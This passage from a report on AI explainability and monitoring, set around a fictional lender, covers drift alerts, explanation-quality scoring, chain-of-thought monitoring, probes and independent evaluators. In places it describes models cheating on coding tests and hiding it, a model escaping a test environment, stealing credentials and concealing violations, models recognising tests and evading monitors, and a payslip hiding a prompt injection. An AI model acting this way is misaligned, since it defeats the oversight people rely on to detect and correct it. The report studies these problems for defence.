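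Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms from simple input monitors by running them on 30 daily batches of data in which nothing had changed and counting the days with an alarm. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

| Cases per day | Days with a false alarm, PSI | Days with a false alarm, Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
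|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The fictional lender receives about 18,000 applications a year, or roughly 70 per working day, so a daily PSI check would give a false alarm almost every day. A weekly check, with about 350 applications, should be fine. A monitor also needs to detect real changes, however. One of the other methods Singh tested rarely gave false alarms but missed nearly all the real changes.

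A fair test of attribution alerts would compare them with simpler monitors on the same real faults, with both set to the same false-alarm rate. *What Changed?* (2026) made this kind of adjustment for other detectors and found two that gave false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried. Mougan, Zafar, Singh and their colleagues didn't make this comparison, so the claim that attribution alerts come earlier than those from simpler monitors is plausible but unproven.

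The lender can run a small version itself by replaying the last three years of applications, including any faults it knows about, and recording when each monitor would have gone off. Since it already calculates SHAP values for its letters, monitoring those values as well takes little extra work. It has no good reason to drop its input checks when it adds this monitoring.

### Explainability debt

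All these monitors look for signs that the model has become less reliable. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes monitoring the explanations themselves, to measure what share of a system's decisions the organisation could still explain properly if asked. The share it couldn't explain is the system's "explainability debt".

Pathak describes a neural network that checked 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud with 98.46% accuracy. Auditors asked whether the explanation for one denied transaction met the required standard. It did not, and neither did the explanations for many other transactions.

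The score for each explanation is:

quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is how much of the variation in predictions the top eight SHAP inputs account for. Agreement is how closely SHAP and LIME rank the inputs, and stability is how similar the explanations for similar decisions are from week to week. An explanation that scored 0.80, 0.50 and 0.90 on these three measures would have a quality of 0.73, below the pass mark of 0.75, so the decision would count as debt. Each week's debt score was the share of 500 sampled decisions whose explanations fell below the pass mark. It rose from 0.11 at launch to 0.23 a year later, when the auditors came, while accuracy stayed the same.

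The published figures don't support Pathak's main claim that the organisation could have predicted the failure six months earlier. Pathak reports that the debt score grew by 0.008 a week, but it rose from 0.11 to 0.23 over 51 weeks, which is about 0.0024 a week. At the reported rate, the score would have gone from 0.17 in week 26 to the organisation's limit of 0.25 in week 36. The forecast was that this would happen in week 50. Pathak counts the forecast as correct because he reports a breach in week 52, but the score that week was 0.23, still within the limit.

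Another finding has a similar problem. Transactions above $10,000 made up 12% of the volume and supposedly 78% of the debt, with 62% of them failing. If 62% of that 12% failed, they would contribute only 0.07 to the total score of 0.23, or about a third. The weekly sample deliberately included more large transactions, so that they made up at least 40% of it, but at that share their failures alone would contribute 0.25, which is more than the whole score.

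It is also unclear whether anyone measured the debt as it built up. Pathak writes that measurement began at launch and that the system triggered an intervention in week 39, but also that nobody was measuring the right thing before the audit. If the organisation received the alerts at the time, the more useful lesson would be why it still failed.

The legal argument is also wrong, because Pathak mistakenly treats Article 13 of the AI Act as already in force and as a duty to explain individual decisions on demand.

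Even with perfect data, the debt score wouldn't measure fidelity, because two methods can give the same wrong reasons every week. A single case from one author, who has applied for a patent on the method, is also weak evidence about how other systems behave.

The underlying idea is still worth using, particularly scoring each type of decision separately. In the fictional lender's validation test, 4.5% of all letters failed, but 50% of letters to people with no credit history did. If the lender repeated that test each quarter and reported the failures by group, it would have a debt score based on a meaningful test.

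### From an alert to a renewed approval

An alert is useful only if someone with the authority to act on it does so. The lender should name that person and set the threshold before release, as it does with its pass marks. It can choose the threshold by calculating NDCG for past months in which it knows of no faults. It also has to consider the combined false alarms from all its monitors. If it runs 20 independent checks each month and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one false alarm in about 18% of months, or roughly two months a year.

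Suppose the alert at 0.81 arrives at the end of March, and the lender's monitoring analyst has two working days to find out whether it is real. The analyst first confirms that nobody has changed the SHAP software or the comparison group, since either change could move the attributions even if the applicants were the same. The analyst then looks at the average attributions, now 0.42 for income, 0.35 for debt ratio and 0.23 for missed payments, and splits them by where the applications came from.

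The whole change comes from a price-comparison site that started sending applications in March and now supplies 30% of them. The site has been putting monthly income in the annual income field, so someone who earns £30,000 a year appears to earn £2,500. The debt ratio divides debt by income, so the same mistake makes it 12 times too high for these applicants. Together, the two inputs have pushed missed payments into last place.

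A simple PSI check on income would have caught this too. If the mistake puts that 30% of applicants in the bottom tenth of incomes, the share in that band rises from 10% to 37% and the PSI is about 0.45. The attribution alert also shows that the mistake is changing the model's predictions, and by roughly how much, which helps the lender decide how urgent the problem is.

The analyst reports the fault to the head of lending, who enters it in the risk register, the organisation's list of known risks and what it is doing about them:

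| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Wrong incomes from one comparison site |
| People affected | About 450 applicants in March |
| Harm | Wrong refusals, and letters with wrong reasons |
| Owner | Head of lending |
| Limit on use | An officer checks a payslip before refusing anyone from this site |
| Deadline | 14 days, after which the lender stops accepting applications from the site |
| Condition for closing | Validator confirms the correction, and the lender has reassessed everyone affected |

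At ten minutes per applicant, the payslip checks would take about 75 hours a month, which gives the lender a reason to fix the fault quickly. Under Gigiu's NHS proposal, a change in explanations after release would signal that the model may need review or retraining.

Retraining would be a mistake here because the new model would learn from the wrong incomes. The lender has to correct the data and rerun the same model. *What Changed?* reports a related problem with detectors that monitor a model's errors. Even after careful tuning, they raised false alarms for retraining when only the inputs had changed.

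Retraining makes sense if the lender's applicants really have changed, or if outcomes show that the old relationships no longer hold. The new model then goes back through the approval gate for later changes, where the validator repeats the fidelity test. If retraining doesn't solve the problem, Pathak's list of remedies is a reasonable guide to the options. Restricting the model's use takes effect immediately, adding explanation methods takes days, retraining takes weeks, and replacing the model with an interpretable one takes months.

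The lender also needs a new baseline for its attributions after retraining, but it should keep the old one. Suppose the weight of missed payments falls by 0.03 each time the lender retrains. No single drop would cause an alert, but after six retrainings the weight would be down from 0.50 to 0.32. A yearly comparison of each input's average attribution with its average in the version that the chief risk officer originally approved would reveal the decline.

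### Using stored reasons

The lender now has to find everyone affected by the income mistake. If it has stored its explanations, it can search for refusals from the comparison site, rerun the model with the correct incomes and see whose result changes. Suppose this reverses 140 refusals. Those applicants should get an offer and an apology. Others would still be refused, but for a different main reason, so they need a new letter.

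The records also help investigators work out when a fault began. If income was the first reason given in 15% of letters every week until 3 March and in 40% afterwards, they know which day's changes to examine. They also need to know what the loan officers saw and did, which is why EASA's data-recording rules for aviation cover the operator's interactions with the system.

For complaints, the lender should keep the letter, the inputs, the model and anything else it needs to recalculate the reasons. It needs the letter to prove which reasons it gave the applicant, and the rest to check whether they were correct. If its version of SHAP uses random samples, the lender also has to store the random seed (the number that determines the samples), or the recalculated reasons may differ just because the samples did.

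Suppose several self-employed applicants complain that their income was higher than the letter stated. The lender can compare how often "income" was the first reason given to self-employed applicants and to employees with the same predicted risk. If the figures are 45% and 20%, the lender might investigate and find that its pipeline uses profit from the most recent tax return, which could be 18 months old.

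Fairness reviews can use the same comparison for groups such as men and women. A difference in reasons may reflect the groups' finances, so it doesn't prove discrimination. Similar reasons don't prove that the model is fair, either. In Zafar and colleagues' experiment, the gap in wrong predictions between two groups widened from 28 to 34 percentage points while SHAP's top inputs stayed the same. Reviewers therefore also need data on outcomes, which the lender mostly lacks for people its model would refuse.

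### What storage costs

Storage itself is cheap. If each application takes 10 kilobytes for its inputs, attributions and letter, 18,000 applications take 180 megabytes a year. Monthly copies of the model and comparison group might add six gigabytes. At 2p per gigabyte per month, storing all of this would cost less than £2 a year. At 10 kilobytes per decision, the system Pathak describes, which makes about 18 million decisions a year, would need about 180 gigabytes a year for its decision records.

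Staff time costs much more than storage. If each false alarm takes two days to investigate at £400 a day, two false alarms a year cost £1,600. The lender also has to keep old software working so that it can rerun old models, control who can see the records, and find a person's data when they ask for it. These costs are harder to estimate, but will probably be many times the storage bill.

The privacy risk depends on what the records contain and how long the lender keeps them. Someone who stole a list of reasons for refusal would learn which applicants had missed payments, had too much debt or had lost income. Fairness reviews may also require data on sex or ethnicity that the lender would otherwise have no reason to hold.

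The GDPR doesn't allow organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it, and a possible future use isn't a good enough reason to keep it. The lender can keep the full record until the applicant can no longer bring a claim, and then delete it. In the meantime, it can store names separately from the attributions and give its monitoring analyst only the attributions. Long-term drift monitoring needs only monthly averages, which the lender can keep after deleting the individual records. An average for a group as small as 14 people could still reveal something about one of them, so the lender should combine small groups before it stores the averages.

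## What can be required of large language models?

Suppose the fictional lender starts using a large language model to read each applicant's payslips, bank statements and covering letter, and to write a one-page summary for the loan officer. The lender's requirement for explaining refusals doesn't fit this model, because it was designed for models that produce a single number from a fixed list of inputs.

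Suppose a file contains 10,000 words and its summary 400. An attribution method could estimate how much each word in the file contributed to each word in the summary, but that would produce four million numbers. Attributing the summary to whole paragraphs would be more manageable. But if a validator deletes a paragraph and reruns the model, the whole summary may come out in different words, and someone has to judge whether its meaning changed. The summary may also contain claims that no document supports. For example, the model might call an employer "well established" because of something in its training data.

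A lender that uses a large language model probably can't look inside it. Most companies send text to a supplier's servers and get text back, so methods that need the model's internal activity are available only to the supplier and people it gives access to. US guidance on model risk leaves out generative AI, and assigning a risk class to each use doesn't make the model easier to explain. The lender therefore has to base its requirements on what each kind of evidence can establish.

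### Reading the chain of thought

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so a model working on a long problem has to write down some of its intermediate results, where people can read them. On an easier problem it can reach the answer internally, and the text may leave out what determined that answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning supported the answer but left out its actual cause.

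Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI got better results the same year with a coding model that sometimes cheated on its tests. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it read the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The two studies are compatible, because cheating on a hard coding task takes planning, unlike following a hint. But when Baker and colleagues penalised the coding model during training for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

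Newer models may be harder to monitor this way. Anthropic reports in its September *System Card* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The chain of thought is therefore useful for detecting faults, such as when the lender's model writes that it is ignoring a bank statement because the file is too long. The lender learns much less when the text shows no problem, and it shouldn't copy the text into a refusal letter as the reason for a decision.

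Whether a model's written reasoning stays readable depends on how developers train the model. Baker and colleagues recommended against strong training pressure on the reasoning itself. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere urged developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and to consider the results when deciding on training and deployment. These recommendations are voluntary, and customers can't see whether developers follow them. Suppliers often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so customers may not have the original text to check.

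### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a model computed one output. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a detailed set of these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using millions of "features", each of which responds to a particular kind of content. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced each other and the answer, and removed the weak links. They then changed features inside the original model to test whether the graph was right.

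In one example, researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. A language model's explanation of itself can therefore be clear but have low fidelity to how it produced the answer.

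Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The second network is also an imperfect copy, so the graph can miss some of the computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid the copy in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by tracing computations through the model's own neurons, the small units that make up a network. They found that neurons give as sparse a description as learned features do, meaning that the description needs a similarly small number of them.

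### Can people understand single neurons?

Researchers turned to learned features because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

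In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 made sense to him. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99% to 100% of them did.

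Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2% to 4%. He warns that these shares depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what qualifies as a single function. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines.

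Goodfire's technical follow-up a month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer numbers from a different Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's error in predicting text by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is an easy test, because random text rarely has anything to do with the neuron's subject, such as Colorado.

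*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. It describes a neuron that responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and contributes "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

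Larger models may be harder to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% increase in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token (a word or part of a word), or roughly 290,000 compared with 14,000, based on the models' published sizes. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear function, 290,000 descriptions are too many for a person to read to explain one word in a loan summary.

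### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether something is present, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind calculates:

score = w · h + b

Here h is a list of numbers describing the activity in one layer of the model, and w and b are values the probe learns from labelled examples. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alert.

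In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried a deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still thought this insufficient as a robust defence, partly because most alerts are false when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them will also flag 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alerts are correct.

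Probes have done well against more elaborate tools. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of prompts, and it made autoencoder research a lower priority. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that hand-picked neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

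Probes also need testing on realistic inputs. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones. They designed new probes to address this, and their work informed those Google now uses to detect misuse of Gemini. Such a probe is a control with a measurable error rate. It doesn't explain why the model produced an output, so an organisation can't use it to give an applicant reasons for a decision.

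### Language models built to be readable

Some researchers train language models to be easier to interpret. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models with nearly all their connections set to zero. The parts of these models that performed a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar overall accuracy. The researchers could follow the whole computation for one of the tasks, choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark.

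Readable language models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability. The accuracy gap between readable and opaque credit models is tiny by comparison. The lender can't buy a readable language model that is good enough to summarise a loan file, which is another reason to leave the credit decision to a separate model.

### What developers examine before release

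Anthropic's April 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview shows how interpretability can contribute to an assessment. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online guide to the system card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then identified which features had affected the model's behaviour. The researchers gave these features labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

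*Overview*, another page of the guide, reports that earlier versions of the model had escaped from a restricted test environment, stolen credentials and covered up rule violations, and that features labelled as concealment and manipulation were active at the time. The active features add to the behavioural evidence by making an innocent mistake less likely. But people choose the labels by looking at what activates a feature, and a feature labelled as concealment might also respond to a crime novel.

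Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, especially in cybersecurity, and not because of interpretability findings.

The model also faced an earlier check, before Anthropic's own staff could use it widely. An anonymous wiki page, *claude mythos preview*, describes a 24-hour period in which a team including interpretability staff ran about 12 quick assessments while the model was kept out of internal agent tools. The page is a weak source for these details, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review process before internal deployment. A worrying interpretability result could presumably delay a model at that stage.

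By September, Anthropic was using its internal analyses of Mythos 5.1 mainly to check how far it could rely on its other alignment tests, which look for behaviour that conflicts with developers' intentions. Citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It released the model with safeguards. In the August risk report, the alignment assessment is one of four arguments that the models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The other three rest on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trains its models.

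The November system card for Mythos 5.2 contains a more specific measurement. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of simulated situations, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The judge gave such a score to 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Models may behave differently when someone is monitoring them, so the figure matters for every other test in the card. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, it is hard to say what percentage should have stopped the release.

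OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied more visibly on the chain of thought. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it used a monitor that read the model's reasoning to estimate how often the model deceived users in real conversations. The estimate was 2.1%, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor, o3. In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind treated automatic monitoring of the chain of thought as a possible safeguard against models that scheme, and expected to need other measures once models could reason in ways a monitor would miss.

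All three developers tie their strictest safeguards mainly to capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An interpretability result can affect the overall judgement of risk, and a sufficiently bad one might well stop a release, but that would depend on senior people finding it convincing, since no limit is set in advance. The fictional lender's fidelity test is stricter in this one respect, because it allows at most four failures in 200 letters.

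### Letting outsiders in

If a customer can't look inside a model, the next best thing is for an independent organisation to look and publish what it finds. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

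These redactions mattered in METR's first report under the arrangement, which was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not about interpretability. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

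On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The scopes below come from the assessors' announcements and OpenAI's, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
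| Goodfire | The internal activity of models, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards good results), and its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |

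Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot with the non-profit lab Transluce appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including their raw chains of thought. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce accepts no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

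The ban on publishing results about internal models matters less to a deployer than to the public, because a deployer uses released models. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's own four-month project, which will cover training and internal use. The project will examine, among other topics, whether reasoning about undermining oversight would be detectable, so it could provide an outside check on whether the chain of thought is still worth reading.

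Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI also held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, though Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a bank wouldn't accept a validator with this relationship to the developers. Anthropic lists independence among its conditions and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

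### Is interpretability ready for this job?

Cammarata's essay made an old disagreement public. People who think interpretability is ready for use in governance can point to results. Goodfire's descriptions predict when neurons will activate, and Anthropic's researchers found signs of concealment in real incidents. Shone and Dunlap showed that comparing neurons before and after extra training helps an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A customer whose supplier claims to have removed something from a model would want to know if it was only hidden, which tests of the model's answers alone might not reveal.

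The critics think these results are a small part of what anyone would need. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports several objections to Cammarata's essay. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. In addition, most of the evidence comes from open models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of the methods to transfer to companies' private models, but notes that outsiders can't check.

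A more basic objection is that interpretability methods can produce false discoveries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Likewise, attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some tests that intervene in the model can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper calls for researchers to test each finding against specific alternative explanations and report its uncertainty. The lender's validator does something similar by shuffling the repayment outcomes and retraining the credit model.

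Hilton and Cammarata disagree less than it seems from their numbers, because knowing what each neuron does is different from knowing what the model does. Suppose researchers understand 97% of neurons and a computation uses 20 of them. If the neurons they don't understand are distributed at random, the chance that they understand all 20 is 54%. For a computation that uses 100 neurons, the chance is 5%. They would also have to understand how the neurons work together, and Cammarata accepts that this is an open question and that his findings aren't a full solution.

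Whether interpretability is ready depends on what it is meant to prove. Researchers need one well-tested finding to establish that a model concealed something in a particular incident. Ruling out any hidden tendency to conceal things would require them to understand nearly everything relevant inside the model, and they are a long way from that. A regulator could reasonably require developers to run probes with published error rates, or to examine a model's internals when investigating serious incidents. It would be premature to let a developer release a model because its researchers had examined its internals and found nothing wrong.

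### What a deployer can require today

The lender can't require a faithful account of how the language model wrote a summary. It can require evidence that lets people check the summary itself:

| Requirement | How the lender checks it |
|---|---|
| Every factual statement links to a passage in the applicant's documents | A validator compares 200 statements with their passages |
| The log is enough to reconstruct what happened | A validator reconstructs 20 cases from the log alone |
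| Irrelevant details don't change the summary | The lender changes them and reruns the model |
| The supplier gives notice before it changes the model | The contract, with repeat tests before any switch |
| The model summarises and doesn't recommend | Staff sample the summaries, and software blocks other uses |

**Sources.** A link from each statement to its source passage makes checking quick, and in experiments explanations have reduced over-reliance when they did this. The validator should also delete the linked passage from some files and rerun the model. If the statement still appears, the model either got it from somewhere else or made it up and found a matching passage afterwards. The pass mark needs care because small error rates add up. If 2% of statements are unsupported, about 26% of 15-statement summaries will contain at least one, assuming the errors are independent.

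A scoring model gives the same answer when the lender reruns it, but a language model may not, and the supplier may have retired the version the lender used. The lender therefore has to keep a log of the summary as well as the documents, instructions, model version and settings. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish between information that a system retrieves, infers, generates or remembers, and the log could use the same labels. A monthly salary of £2,500 that the model copied from a payslip is retrieved, an annual salary of £30,000 that it worked out from that is inferred, and a figure left over from an earlier conversation is remembered. If the annual figure is wrong because the applicant works only nine months a year, the lender can see from the label that it should check the calculation.

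The lender should also log suspicious instructions found in documents. An applicant could hide a line of white text in a payslip telling the model to describe them as low-risk. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, recommend logging such attacks and having a procedure for escalating incidents.

The lender can test for unfair treatment without seeing inside the model by changing details in a file and comparing the summaries. It might take 200 files, give each one two different names, and generate five summaries per version. At 2p each, these 2,000 summaries would cost £40. Repeated summaries of the same file will differ anyway, so the lender needs to check whether changing the name produces bigger differences than repetition does. If summaries for one set of names mention "irregular income" noticeably more often, the lender has found a problem, even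 though it doesn't know the cause.

A supplier's system card is a good start, but the supplier writes it, and Anthropic acknowledges that it ran most of the evaluations of its September models itself. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. In the EU, the AI Act entitles companies that build their own systems on a general-purpose model to documentation of its capabilities and limitations. The lender could also ask whether training rewarded or penalised the chain of thought, how often the supplier's monitors miss problems, and what the supplier redacted from outside assessments. A small lender has little bargaining power and may get no answers, but it can choose a supplier that has already published some of them.

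**Limits on use.** The language model shouldn't recommend a decision or write the reasons for one. The reasons in a refusal letter come from the credit model, whose explanations the lender can test, and from the officer if they overruled it. An officer who relied on something in the summary has to find it in the applicant's documents and cite the document, so that the applicant can check it and dispute any error.
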